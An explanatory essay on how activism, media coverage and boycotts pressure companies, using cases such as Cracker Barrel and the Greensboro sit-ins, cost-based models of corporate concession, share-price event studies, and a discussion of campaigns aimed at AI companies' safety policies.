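# Outside pressure on companies over AI ethics: activism, media coverage and share prices

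## What outside pressure is and how to tell whether it worked

Outside pressure on a company is an attempt by people who do not run it to change what it does. Protesters picket its premises, journalists publish information its executives want to keep private, customers stop buying from it, and investors submit proposals to its annual meeting. Campaigners used these methods on restaurants, clothing brands and oil companies long before they used them on companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the research concerns the older campaigns.

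"AI ethics" is a loose name for several kinds of dispute with AI companies. Some are about bias, where a system makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another. Others are about surveillance, such as police use of face recognition, about military use, or about harm to users, such as chatbots that encourage a distressed person to self-harm. Some campaigners want companies to stop building more powerful systems altogether, because they fear that people will misuse them on a large scale or lose control of them. A company can meet some of these demands by repairing a product, but to meet others it would have to give up a contract or its main line of business, so there is no reason to expect the same pressure to work equally well on all of them.

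Researchers divide a company's stakeholders into primary and secondary. The company depends directly on primary stakeholders, such as investors, customers and employees. Secondary stakeholders have an interest in the company's conduct but no direct power over it, and activist groups are the usual example. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two things that dissatisfied people can do. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing what displeases them, which he called voice. Managers learn little from exit alone. If a restaurant loses fifty diners, its managers may not notice, and they won't know why the diners left unless somebody explains. An activist group that never bought anything from the company cannot exit, so it has only voice unless it can persuade customers or investors to act.

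Researchers call it private politics when such a group presses the company itself instead of asking a legislature for a law. One example, from the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003), is Greenpeace's campaign against Coca-Cola, which ended with the company announcing that it would eliminate hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, from its refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

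### Cracker Barrel, 1991 to 2002

Cracker Barrel Old Country Store, a Tennessee-based restaurant chain, faced nearly every form of private politics over a dozen years. In January 1991 its headquarters ordered the dismissal of all employees who failed "to demonstrate normal heterosexual values", according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cracker Barrel Boycotts*. At least eleven people lost their jobs, and as many as sixteen came forward. Few states had laws against such dismissals. The law review article *Twenty Years of Shareholder Proposals After Cracker Barrel* reproduces the separation notice of Cheryl Summerville, a cook in Douglasville, Georgia, which gave the reason as "The employee is gay".

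The company soon retreated, but only partly. The Los Angeles Times' *Decision to Fire Gays Stirs Anger* (1991) describes two company statements that campaigners gave to reporters. The first, dated 21 February, set out the policy, though other accounts put the policy in January, so this was probably not its first appearance. In the second, dated a day later, a vice president conceded a possible "overreaction" and wrote that "we have revisited our thinking". But the chairman, Dan Evins, then told a Nashville newspaper that the chain would not employ gay people where their presence might cause disruption in rural communities.

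Activists called a boycott (an organized refusal to buy) of Cracker Barrel and took their protest (a collective, public show of discontent) inside its restaurants. On 17 March about fifty people led by Queer Nation Atlanta, a gay rights group, sat down in the Douglasville restaurant at its busiest hours, ordered one drink each and kept their tables for at least two hours. *Activists' Seige of Cracker Barrel Continues* (Garvey and Kaupman, 1991) reported that customers who faced a 45-minute wait walked away. The group's spokesperson, Lynn Cothren, said the protesters would stop if Cracker Barrel rehired the dismissed workers with back pay, added sexual orientation to its antidiscrimination policy, and apologized publicly with restitution to the gay community.

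Press exposure had its own brief effect. After several national newspapers printed Summerville's name, two managers offered her the job back with back pay. She told them this was not enough without a new policy and a public apology. According to Summerville's account in Garvey and Kaupman, they withdrew the offer two days later.

Cracker Barrel did not depend on Queer Nation, a secondary stakeholder, but New York City's pension funds owned 80,803 of the chain's shares. On 12 March the funds' trustees wrote to Evins, worried that boycotts and pickets might hurt the value of the stock. Evins answered that sales had not suffered. Carl Owens of Queer Nation urged gay people to buy one share each, which would turn outsiders into owners and burden the company with mailing out one-cent dividends. By Owens's count, cited in *Bias is Bad for Business* (Greer, 2017), the number of shareholders rose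 from 4,500 in 1991 to 11,500 in 1993. Seven thousand single shares carried almost no voting power compared with the 268,284 shares that one New York fund held by 1993.

The fund used its shares to file a shareholder resolution, a proposal that is put to a vote at the annual meeting and is usually not binding. It asked the company to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation. In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, allowed Cracker Barrel to leave the proposal off the ballot, reasoning that hiring was part of day-to-day management. The fund sued the SEC. The first vote, in November 1993, drew 15.6 percent support. The Los Angeles Times' *15.6% of Cracker Barrel Investors Back First Shareholders Resolution for Gay Rights* compared this with similar resolutions that asked only for a report, which had recently drawn 7.2 percent at Wal-Mart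 and 8 percent at General Electric. The street protests had stopped by 1994. The SEC let the resolution back onto the ballot in 1998, and shareholders rejected it again.

Accounts of the ending differ. The New Georgia Encyclopedia says the resolution passed in 2002 with 58 percent. The Advocate (2002), a gay news magazine, reported in December that no sponsor came to the meeting of 26 November to introduce the proposal, so no formal vote took place, although a company official acknowledged that it would have won a majority of the votes cast. The Advocate's account is contemporary and more detailed, and it explains how the confusion could arise. Either way, the board then voted unanimously to add sexual orientation to the company's nondiscrimination policy, and announced this on 4 December. Written protection took almost twelve years, although the order to fire people had officially lasted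 only a matter of weeks.

### Four outcomes

Whether a campaign worked depends on which outcome one measures, and people often confuse four of them: attention, cost to the company, concession and lasting implementation.

Attention is the easiest result to get and to prove. Summerville appeared on *Oprah* and *20/20* within the year, but the company did not adopt the policy for another eleven years.

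The cost to the company is harder to establish. By one estimate, Cracker Barrel's shares fell in January 1991 to 26 percent below the return that the movement of the whole market would have predicted. This is weak evidence that protest hurt the company, because the protests had not yet begun. Summerville lost her job in mid-February, the Los Angeles Times was covering the dispute as news at the end of February, and the Douglasville sit-in took place in March. Perhaps investors had early word of the memo, or the estimate has the wrong month, or unrelated news moved the shares. The Pamphleteer's *The Transformation of Cracker Barrel*, an opinionated piece in a local magazine with little sympathy for the campaign, reports that the price showed no disruption and more than doubled over the next year. The two claims are not strictly incompatible, since a share can drop in one month and double in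 twelve.

There is no sign of lost sales either. Troester, Fujinaka and Montgomery's company history, *CBRL Group, Inc*, records profits up 50 percent in 1991, to $22.8 million, and up another 48 percent in 1992. However, the chain was opening more than twenty restaurants a year, and that growth could hide falling sales at the old ones. By comparison, Cracker Barrel had a visible loss of sales in 2025, when customers rebelled against a new logo and redesigned restaurants. Fortune (2025) reported that revenue fell 5.7 percent in the three months to 31 October and same-store restaurant sales fell 4.7 percent. In a letter to a Florida state fund, Cracker Barrel (2025) had counted five consecutive quarters of same-store growth before that. Sales fell that quarter even though executives had restored the old logo in August. They did so before most of those sales figures existed, which suggests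 that they acted on the outcry and not on measured losses.

A concession is a public promise or act that meets at least part of what a campaign demands. Cracker Barrel met one of Cothren's three terms, the change of policy. The Nation's *A Win at Cracker Barrel* celebrated the result but noted that the company never rehired the dismissed workers. The company also called the policy an overreaction, which fell short of an apology with restitution.

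Lasting implementation means that the company carries out the concession and keeps to it. Promises can be misleading evidence of this. Giugni and Grasso (2019), in *Economic Outcomes of Social Movements*, describe research finding that companies facing shareholder resolutions tend to adopt structures meant to demonstrate a commitment to social responsibility, such as fuller disclosure or a new internal body, which may or may not change anything else. Cracker Barrel kept its written commitment on sexual orientation for a long time. Its *Labor and Human Rights Policy* (2021) and *Code of Business Conduct and Ethics* (2024) both list sexual orientation by name. Its *Labor & Human Rights Policy* (2026) drops the list and commits the company only to keeping its workplaces free of discrimination on characteristics that federal and state law protect.

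Documents like these show what the company promised, not how its managers behaved. A separate dispute shows what checking behavior can involve. After the Justice Department found widespread discrimination against Black diners at Cracker Barrels in seven states, the company signed a consent order in 2004 that provided for an outside auditor and random tests by undercover diners, according to Troester, Fujinaka and Montgomery. The 2002 promise to gay employees came with no comparable checks.

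### Why cause is hard to show

To credit a campaign with a change, one has to know what the company would have done without it, and nobody can observe that counterfactual. The Nation pointed out that nobody knows how much gay people and their allies would have spent at Cracker Barrel without the boycott. The same uncertainty applies to the 2002 decision.

Julie Davis, a company spokeswoman, called that decision a "simple matter of listening to the shareholders". The timing fits her account, since the announcement came eight days after the meeting. But the company faced other pressures too. In August 2002 the Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights organization in Washington, had published its first Corporate Equality Index, which rated 319 companies on their treatment of gay employees and customers. The index resembles a public audit, in which outsiders test a company's products or conduct against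 a fixed standard and publish the results by name. Cracker Barrel was one of three companies to score zero. Another, the arms maker Lockheed Martin, announced the same change of policy two weeks before Cracker Barrel did, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Since two of the three lowest scorers changed policy within a month, the cause was probably wider than one pension fund's resolution. Cracker Barrel was also fighting lawsuits over race discrimination, including a $100 million class action from late 2001, and had reasons to want a better reputation as an employer.

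These explanations are hard to separate, because some of the causes worked through others. The pension trustees first wrote to Evins partly because of the boycotts and pickets. By bringing in investors who could vote, the boycott may have mattered a great deal even if it cost the chain no measurable money. The Nation took roughly this view and gave most of the credit to ten years of organizing among shareholders. The Pamphleteer stressed the zero score and the long run of bad press. The record is not enough to decide between these accounts. It is also unclear what moved investors from 15.6 percent support to a majority, though nine years of changing public opinion must be part of the answer.

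Comparing many campaigns is an unreliable way to measure the effect of pressure, because activists choose their targets. If they prefer companies that look ready to yield, a high success rate among targets is weak evidence of how other companies would respond. If they go after the worst offenders, pressure will look weaker than it is. There is theoretical reason to expect some selection of this kind. In the model in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, activists who cooperate with companies choose a socially responsible company over one that only seeks profit whenever companies would reject the demands of confrontational activists. Targeted companies therefore differ from others before a campaign starts.

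The known cases are also a skewed sample. Research on private politics has concentrated on large campaigns such as consumer boycotts, as *Private Politics Daily* (2016) points out, and people retell the ones that ended in victory. Historians can reconstruct the Cracker Barrel dispute in detail because Owens kept papers and a university archived them. A sit-in that a company ignored for a month and everyone then forgot probably left few records.

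### Five questions for a case history

A single case cannot show what would have happened without the pressure, but five questions help limit the guesswork. The 2026 rewording at Cracker Barrel is a fair test of them because by then the pressure was coming from the opposite side.

1. What did the campaigners demand? In July 2025 a conservative legal group asked a federal agency to investigate the company, in America First Legal's *Investigation Request* (2025), for discriminatory employment practices. In August, during the uproar over the logo, activists including Robby Starbuck attacked its past support for gay causes. An investigation is not the same thing as a reworded policy, and neither is an end to sponsoring Pride parades.

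2. What happened, and in what order? That August the company took down the Pride page on its website. It had already changed its employee groups "months ago", a spokesperson told Fox Business' *Cracker Barrel confirms removing Pride page, changes to business resource groups*. If that is right, the August outcry did not cause the change to the groups.

3. What reason did the company give? For the web page, it was the removal of "out-of-date content". Executives have an obvious motive not to credit campaigners, since doing so invites the next campaign. A denial of influence is therefore worth less than an admission.

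4. What else could explain the change? In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that the federal ban on sex discrimination at work covers sexual orientation. A company lawyer might have cut the list from the policy simply as redundant.

5. Did it last? The wording that the board adopted in 2002 had a counterpart in the code of conduct twenty-two years later. The rewording is at most a year old.

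## Theory: when a company gains by giving in

Cracker Barrel's profits rose during the boycott, and its board held out for more than eleven years. The Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, lost about half its profit to the sit-ins of 1960 and held out for less than six months. Joseph Luders, who studied how southern businesses and officials responded to the civil rights movement, explains such differences by comparing two costs. The disruption cost is what a campaign costs its target for as long as the target refuses. The concession cost is what the target loses, or expects to lose, by doing what the campaign asks. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses that Luders predicts:

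| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: refuses firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: gives in | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

### Woolworth's in Greensboro

On 1 February 1960 four Black students sat down at the store's whites-only lunch counter and stayed until after closing time. By 5 February nearly 300 students had joined the protest, according to NCpedia, an online encyclopedia of North Carolina. The store's manager, Clarence Harris, estimated that it lost about $200,000 in sales that year. Object of History's *Segregation is Wrong* reports that sales fell 20 percent and profits 50 percent. NCpedia reports that sales fell by half, which looks like a confusion of the two figures. Harris estimated that Black customers brought in only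 5 percent of the store's trade, so a boycott by them alone cannot explain the loss. Most of the missing customers were probably white people avoiding the disturbance.

Harris also feared the cost of conceding. Decades later Jibreel Khazan, one of the four students, recalled Harris saying of the other stores, "they will get my business and I'll get shut down" (Byrne 2015, *Curly Harris Papers*). On the fourth day Harris offered to integrate the counter if Kress, a rival store nearby, and others did the same, but they refused. In June Woolworth's Atlanta office approved integration on the same condition, and this time Kress and another store agreed. Woolworth's and Kress opened their counters to Black customers on 25 July. Months of lost sales had raised the disruption cost, but the agreement also lowered the concession cost, because white customers who objected now had fewer places to go.

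Managers in other cities faced the same problem. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) recounts that in Austin, Texas, the managers of Woolworth's and Kress would not desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them. The study compared 334 southern cities and found that a sit-in in early 1960 multiplied the odds of desegregated lunch counters by the end of that year by about five, after allowing for local politics, economic conditions and civil rights organizations. Sit-ins in nearby cities also raised the odds, so managers seem to have reacted to the prospect of disruption as well as to actual disruption. This is good evidence that protest mattered, but weaker evidence for Luders's account of why, since nobody measured what each store stood to lose by desegregating or by refusing.

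Whether a company gives in depends on the cost its managers expect, and they can be badly wrong. Wright argues in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* that desegregation turned out to be extremely good for southern business, although most owners had believed segregation was the profitable choice.

Some targets do not seem to weigh costs at all. Turner and De Fazio applied the model to Northern Ireland in 1968, where William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced high costs both ways, with civil rights marchers pressing from one side and loyalists from the other. The model predicts that Craig would vacillate, but he resisted throughout, lost his post and went on resisting out of office. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model should include ideology and emotion. The original model can be tested only if somebody estimates the costs before the target decides. Afterwards, an analyst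 could make any decision fit by adding a cost, such as the self-respect Craig would have lost by conceding.

### A rule with numbers

Luders's comparison is about one campaign at a time. A company that gives in also shows other campaigners that pressure works, and it may pay for that later. With this added, a company gains by conceding when

D × T > C + q × N

D is the disruption cost per month, T is the number of months the company expects the campaign to last, and C is the concession cost. A concession raises the chance of another campaign by q, and that campaign would cost N.

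In an invented example, critics want an AI company to drop a minor feature that turns photographs of strangers into videos. Their campaign costs the company $1 million a month in cancelled subscriptions and staff time, and executives expect it to last six months, so holding out would cost $6 million. Dropping the feature would cost $2 million. Executives also think that giving in would raise the chance of another campaign by 20 percentage points, and that such a campaign would cost $5 million, which adds $1 million to the expected cost of giving in. The company can therefore expect to save $3 million by giving in.

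Now suppose the critics want the same company to stop developing more powerful models, which is its main line of business. Their campaign costs the company $10 million a month for two years, or $240 million in total. Stopping would cost it $20 billion in future profit, so it refuses, even if it doesn't fear further demands. To change that decision, campaigners would have to inflict more than $830 million of damage every month for the two years.

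The threat of a law is often too weak a reason to give in. A 10 percent chance that a legislature will impose the same stop adds $2 billion to the expected cost of refusing, which is still far too little. A law that would cost the company no more than the voluntary change cannot justify giving in by itself, because the law may never pass. For the company to gain by giving in, the law must be nearly certain, or cost much more than what the campaigners want, or the campaign itself must also be very expensive.

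A company faces the same costs after it concedes. Once the campaign ends, the disruption cost drops to almost nothing, while a promise to forgo revenue costs money every month. The company then gains by breaking its promise, unless it expects the campaign to return. Nestlé did something like this during the boycotts over its marketing of infant formula, when it made minor concessions and later reneged on them, according to Egorov and Harstad (2013), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*. A concession that is expensive to reverse, such as dismantling a structure, should last longer.

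### Choosing a target, and what to threaten

Economists have turned this reasoning into formal models, the most influential of which are by David Baron of Stanford University. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron 2001) models an activist whose power comes from the possibility that the public will support the cause. *Private Politics* (Baron 2003) adds models of how consumers decide whether to join a boycott and how the activist and the company bargain to end it.

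Baron and Diermeier (2006), in *Strategic Activism And Nonmarket Strategy*, describe a campaign as a demand, a reward for meeting it (such as praise) and a threat of harm for refusing. The company concedes if the reward plus the avoided harm is worth at least as much as the profit it would give up. The activist does not know whether the company is the kind that responds to such offers and can only estimate the probability that it is.

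Most of the results depend on that probability. An activist has to deliver the reward only if the company accepts and the harm only if it refuses, so threatening a company that will probably give in is likely to take few resources. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, if rewards and harm take equal resources to produce, a company with an even chance of yielding is threatened with as much harm as it is offered in reward. If the chance of yielding is 80 percent, the threatened harm is four times the reward. The activist also demands more when the company is more likely to yield. Responsive companies are therefore attractive targets, and they face harsher campaigns when activists choose them.

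This gives companies a reason to look stubborn. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who had already won agreements from Coca-Cola and Seven Up, threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott unless it gave Black-owned firms 15 percent of its purchases and similar shares of its bank deposits and distributorships. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes how the chairman refused to meet Jackson while another executive followed him from city to city, holding press conferences about the company's record. Jackson never got the agreement, but the company's record on minority employment was fairly good, so its toughness may not have been the only reason.

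A company might instead improve before anyone asks, but activists can treat the improvement as the new starting point and demand more. In Baron and Diermeier's example, an activist demands just as large a further step from a company with good practices as from one with bad practices, so improving early does not reduce the demand. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It eases if activists have a reputation for leaving companies alone after a deal, or if they can choose among several companies and each tries to look better than the others.

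The oil company BP had publicly acknowledged that burning oil causes global warming. When environmental groups called a boycott of Exxon Mobil in 2001, they singled it out for refusing to accept this. But BP's green advertising also gave activists a standard to hold it to. A Greenpeace campaigner said the brand had given the group "the impetus to push them to fulfill the implicit promises they've made".

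If companies change in order to avoid campaigns, a count of campaigns understates the effect of pressure. Baron reasonably compares this to the presidential veto, which presidents use rarely, partly because Congress writes bills with it in mind. But this reasoning also makes the theory hard to refute, since companies in an industry with few campaigns could either fear activists or ignore them.

Egorov and Harstad model a boycott as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose money and each hopes the other will quit first. Activists keep going because a boycott makes the company more likely to change its practices or, if there is a regulator, because it makes a law more likely. The company may then change its practices first to avoid a law, which Egorov and Harstad assume would cost it more than a change of its own design. In their model, a regulator's presence makes boycotts shorter and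 less likely to win a concession directly. A campaign can therefore replace regulation or lead to it. The oil company Shell gave in to Greenpeace in 1995 without a new law, whereas Nestlé outlasted repeated boycotts until governments intervened, including India's, which in 2003 effectively banned its promotion of breast-milk substitutes.

### How pressure might work

The models treat harm as a single quantity, but a campaign can hurt or persuade a company in several ways, each with different observable effects.

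The simplest reason for a company to give in is lost revenue. Shell had planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the Atlantic off Scotland. Drivers in Germany could easily switch to another brand of gasoline, and Shell's sales there fell by 20 to 30 percent, and by up to 40 percent in some areas. If companies give in to protect revenue, pressure should work on those that sell to consumers with easy alternatives, and hardly at all on makers of machine tools. Companies should also make concessions after sales fall, and make more of them when sales fall further.

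A company's reputation can suffer before its sales fall, or even if they never do. In such cases, its public image should predict its response better than its sales do. The company will probably also prefer remedies that the public can see, whether or not they solve the problem.

Protest may also work by conveying information. King argues in *Social Movements as Information Signals* that movements often get results without much disruption because they tell decision-makers something new about their surroundings. If so, the first protest should matter more than the tenth, and a protest about a widely known problem should matter little even if it is large. Neither prediction would follow if protests worked through disruption instead. Share prices offer one way to test these predictions.

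A campaign can recruit people who have more power over the company than the campaigners do. Worker representatives on the supervisory board of Shell's German subsidiary condemned the sinking plan, and Germany's economics minister joined the boycott. New York's pension funds played a similar part at Cracker Barrel. If this recruitment is what makes companies give in, a small protest can succeed long after it has ended, provided it reached people with that power.

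If companies make concessions because they fear regulation, they should make most of them when a bill looks likely to pass and stop if it fails. Companies across an industry should also make concessions at about the same time, including those that no activist has named.

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's militant wing brings to its moderate wing. Unlike in the other mechanisms, the group that makes the threat may get nothing while a milder group gets a deal. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, tested this in an online experiment about internet privacy. Participants played two companies, a cooperative activist group that would endorse and protect one of them, and a confrontational group that would attack the other. The companies competed for protection by offering stronger privacy policies. In the simplest version of the theory, each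 company should offer the endorsement's value plus the harm it would escape. Offers were $8 to $14 below that, but they rose as the threat grew. How extreme or moderate the groups seemed to participants had little effect on the offers, which suggests that companies turned to the moderates for protection, not because the militants made the moderates look reasonable.

The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives when the rules make them explicit. Real executives may not distinguish moderates from militants, and militants can discredit a cause that both groups share. The rules also required the company under attack to concede, so it could not fight back.

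### Does criticism punish improvement?

The hold-up problem has become a practical dispute among critics of AI companies. Several developers have published responsible scaling policies, which are written commitments about the safeguards they will adopt as their models become more capable. One campaign attacked these policies as inadequate and ran advertisements quoting AI executives who had admitted that the technology could end in catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, who had previously campaigned for better treatment of farm animals, objected in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. He argued that executives will be less frank about danger if their admissions are used in attack ads, and that companies will not publish a partial safety policy if it brings them more abuse than having none. He pointed to Mercy for Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes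 for a promise on chicken welfare that fell well short of ending abuse, and so showed its competitors that they could benefit from moving first.

Critics replied that executives who believe their product might kill everyone, and build it anyway, deserve no praise, and that the public has a right to know what they believe. One commenter also doubted that AI leaders would go quiet, since others would then take over the public debate, and proposed that one group attack while another praises. Johnston accepted this division of labor, but argued that while militancy about an issue in general may make a modest reform look attractive, attacking the reform itself does not. In Johnston's experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had only spread the false idea that the reform was meaningless. The commenter came to agree with Johnston on that point.

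Other research on this is mixed. In Baron, Neale and Rao's experiment, some participants could set a different level of attack for each company. They spent about $12 against the one that already had a basic privacy policy and about $21 against the one that had none, so people do not automatically punish partial progress. However, the participants were online volunteers, not committed activists. By contrast, Egorov and Harstad cite a model by Besanko, Diermeier and Abito in which a company with a secure reputation has little reason to keep investing in it, so activists get more effort from the company by occasionally destroying its reputation when it becomes too good. Johnston's argument seems right about attacks on the improvement itself, but it is much weaker against continued pressure over what a company has still not done, particularly if the campaigners say in advance what would satisfy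 them.

### Predictions for AI companies

In theory, companies should be most likely to give in to demands that cost little to meet, are specific and are visible to customers, such as removing a feature, adding a warning or publishing a policy. These demands should succeed most often against companies that sell chatbots to the public, because a dissatisfied user can switch in minutes. They should succeed less often against a company that sells face recognition to police departments, because those departments may want exactly what the protesters object to. Demands to stop developing more powerful models should fail because protesters can't realistically cause enough disruption to make a company agree.

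Contracts with armed forces may fall in between. If a contract is valuable and the employees who object are hard to replace, giving in and resisting are both costly, and Luders's model predicts that the company will vacillate. It would probably make narrow promises, word them ambiguously and reverse them once attention moves on.

The theories differ on how activists will treat a company that advertises its concern for safety. Activists should make larger demands of it if they reason as Baron and Diermeier suppose, but campaign against it more gently if they behave like the participants in the privacy experiment.

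Competition between developers raises both costs. The disruption cost rises because unhappy customers can go elsewhere, and the concession cost rises because a developer that stops alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, which is what Harris feared in Greensboro. The rise in the concession cost is almost certainly the larger of the two for a halt in development, though it may be the smaller for a minor feature. If $15 billion of the invented $20 billion is business that rivals would take, a halt that bound every developer would cost this company only $5 billion. That is still far more than the $240 million cost of the campaign, so agreement among rivals would not be enough without much stronger pressure or a law.

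Executives in this position should refuse to stop alone but offer to stop if everyone else does. Harris made that offer on the fourth day and kept to it when his rivals finally agreed. But a company risks nothing by making the offer when its rivals are sure to refuse. The test of its sincerity is whether it lobbies for or against a rule that would bind them all.

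## Share prices after protests and boycotts

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn. If a protest will reduce sales, or reveals a problem investors had overlooked, the price should fall as soon as they hear about it, long before any loss appears in the accounts. Researchers have therefore used share prices to measure what protests cost their targets. But prices also move every day for many other reasons, so a share that falls 2 percent on the day of a sit-in might have fallen as much without it.

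### How an event study works

An event study estimates how far a piece of news moved a share price beyond what the movement of the whole market explains. The researcher starts with an estimation period, usually about a year of trading days before the event, and works out how the share normally moves with the market. This gives a formula for the share's expected return (a return is the percentage change in price over a day):

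expected return = α + β × market return

Beta (β) measures how strongly the share follows the market. A share with a beta of 1.2 typically falls 1.2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on days when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The researcher then chooses an event window, the days around the event when the news could have reached investors, and adds up its abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return (CAR).

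Suppose protesters occupy the lobby of an invented company whose alpha is 0.02 percent and whose beta is 1.2:

| | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | −0.50% | −0.58% | −0.80% | −0.22% |
| Day of the protest | −1.00% | −1.18% | −2.40% | −1.22% |
| Day after | +0.30% | +0.38% | +0.50% | +0.12% |
| Sum | −1.20% | −1.38% | −2.70% | **−1.32%** |

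The share fell 2.7 percent in three days, but the market accounts for about half of that. The CAR is −1.32 percent.

The last step is to check whether chance could have produced a CAR of this size. Suppose the company's abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5 percentage points. Over several days the random ups and downs partly cancel, so the spread grows only with the square root of the number of days, to about 2.6 points over three days. Dividing −1.32 by 2.6 gives a t-statistic of −0.5. Researchers usually look for a t-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance alone produces about one time in twenty, so this fall could easily be luck. But if 100 such companies had an average CAR of −1.32 percent, and their prices moved independently, the t-statistic would be about −5. Event studies therefore work much better for the average of a hundred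 protests than for a single protest, where they are nearly useless.

### Protests, 1962 to 1990

The best-known application to protest is by the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007). They used New York Times reports from 1962 to 1990 to identify protests against publicly traded American companies, and found share prices for 342 of the protests. These covered 45 issues, most often labor (67 protests), nuclear safety (38) and discrimination against African Americans (25). King and Soule began their main window twenty trading days before each protest, because activists often announce their plans, and ended it five days after.

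The average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was −1.03 percent. But in 68 cases the company had other important news in the same weeks, such as an earnings announcement, a lawsuit or layoffs. Excluding these cases, the average was −0.40 percent. This implies that the excluded cases averaged about −3.6 percent and accounted for more than two thirds of the total decline, although they made up a fifth of the sample. Protesters may still have caused some of that decline, since a lawsuit can arise from the same grievance as a protest, but there is no way to separate their effect.

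The timing of the losses is also informative:

| Event window | All 342 protests | 274 without other company news |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days before to 5 days after | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 5 days before to 5 days after | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| Day before and day of the protest | −0.27% | −0.30% |

Across all the protests, more than half of the loss came at least six days before anyone protested. King and Soule think some investors heard about the protests early. The companies' troubles may also have come first and attracted the protesters, since King and Soule found that activists tended to choose large companies with weak cash flow, although correcting for this statistically hardly changed their results. In the cleaner cases, the loss is concentrated in the two days when a protest would be expected to cause one. I would therefore put more weight on the 0.3 percent than on the usually quoted 1 percent.

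Even that figure is uncertain. The test statistics for the cleaner cases are −1.90, −2.02 and −1.93, so two of the three fall just short of 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level, although the paper marks all three as significant. The test also gives extra weight to shares whose prices normally move little. A plain average provides weaker evidence of a fall. The 26-day CARs in King and Soule's regression sample had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the average of 274 cases has a margin of error of about one point either way, well above the fall of 0.40 points.

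King and Soule then compared 255 of the protests to see which coincided with larger falls. Other things equal, the CAR was about 4 points lower for protests about labor and 5.5 points lower for those about consumer complaints. Each additional paragraph in The New York Times was associated with a further fall of 0.1 points, and the median article had eight paragraphs. This does not prove that longer coverage caused larger falls, because editors give more space to more serious disputes, and investors may have reacted to how serious the dispute was.

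A press release from BYU (Brigham Young University, where King then worked) illustrates the finding with a Mohawk blockade of freight trains in Ontario in April 2006. The newspaper ran thirteen paragraphs on the blockade, and the railway's shares dropped 5.8 percent below their expected return. At a tenth of a point per paragraph, the coverage would account for 1.3 points of that drop, and the stopped trains are a more obvious explanation for the rest.

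Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a significant difference. In the BYU release, King interprets this to mean that investors respond more to information than to immediate financial damage. But the study had little chance of detecting either effect. The average protest had only 90 participants, so few were large. About 7 percent of the protests, or some eighteen, came with a boycott, and the estimate for them is compatible with anything from an extra loss of 2 points to a gain of more than 6.

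The evidence partly supports King's theory that protests work by conveying information. As the theory predicts, share prices fell less at companies that were already much in the news. But King and Soule found no sign that protests against a company in the previous five years reduced the share-price reaction to a new protest.

### Boycotts

Studies disagree about whether boycotts lower or raise the target company's share price. Pruitt and Friedman (1986) examined 21 consumer boycotts and found that the targets' shares lost value. White and Kare, in *The Impact Of Consumer Boycotts On The Stock Prices Of Target Firms*, also found that shares fell after boycotts were announced, and rose when the boycotts ended. But Koku, Akhigbe and Springer (1997), in *The Financial Impact of Boycotts and Threats of Boycott*, found that target companies gained value on the day of the boycott.

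*The Impact of Union-Sponsored Boycotts on the Stock Prices of Target Firms* (Pruitt, Wei and White, 1988) shows one reason for the disagreement. It covers 16 union boycotts of companies including Coca-Cola, Shell and the meatpacker Hormel. From four days before the announcement to five days after, the shares lost 2.33 percent, or almost $40 million for a company of average size in the sample. Over the next fifteen trading days they gained 2.02 percent, which nearly erased the loss. Pruitt and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect lasting damage.

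The study also reports the average abnormal return for each day, so readers can test other windows. These returns add up to a gain of 0.8 percent from the day before the announcement to the day after, a loss of 0.5 percent over King and Soule's window, which starts twenty days before the announcement, and a gain of 1.5 percent over all 41 days. The ten-day window that produced the significant loss starts just after the cumulative return peaked and ends just before a partial recovery. With 16 companies, the choice of window can determine the result, and a researcher who chooses it after seeing the prices can find either a fall or a rise.

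In theory, share prices could also move in either direction, because investors care about the concession cost as well as the disruption cost. A share may fall on news of a boycott because investors expect lost sales, or because they expect the company to give in to an expensive demand, so a fall is not a clean measure of disruption. The price may rise if investors had feared a worse campaign, or if they take the boycott as a sign that management has refused to give in.

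Media coverage seems to matter for boycotts too. King (2011) studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and treated a falling share price and national media attention as separate kinds of disruption. According to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), targets' share prices fell nearly 1 percent for each day of national print coverage. That is a large effect, but as with the paragraph count, it is unclear how much of it the coverage caused, because a boycott that is hurting a company is also more newsworthy.

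Boycotts that start online have a weaker record. *On the effectiveness of consumer boycotts organized through the internet* (Koku, 2012) found that those launched by individuals did no economic harm to their targets. Established organizations may do better. *The Power of Stakeholders' Voice* (Gomez-Carrasco and Michelon) analyzed more than 1.5 million tweets about Spanish banks over 187 days in 2013 and 2014. Share prices and trading volume responded to how much trade unions tweeted, but not to how many followers the unions had. When consumer associations protested, prices fell if the protests reached many users, regardless of how often the associations posted. Unions probably tweet most when a bank announces bad news, however, so the news itself may explain part of the fall in prices.

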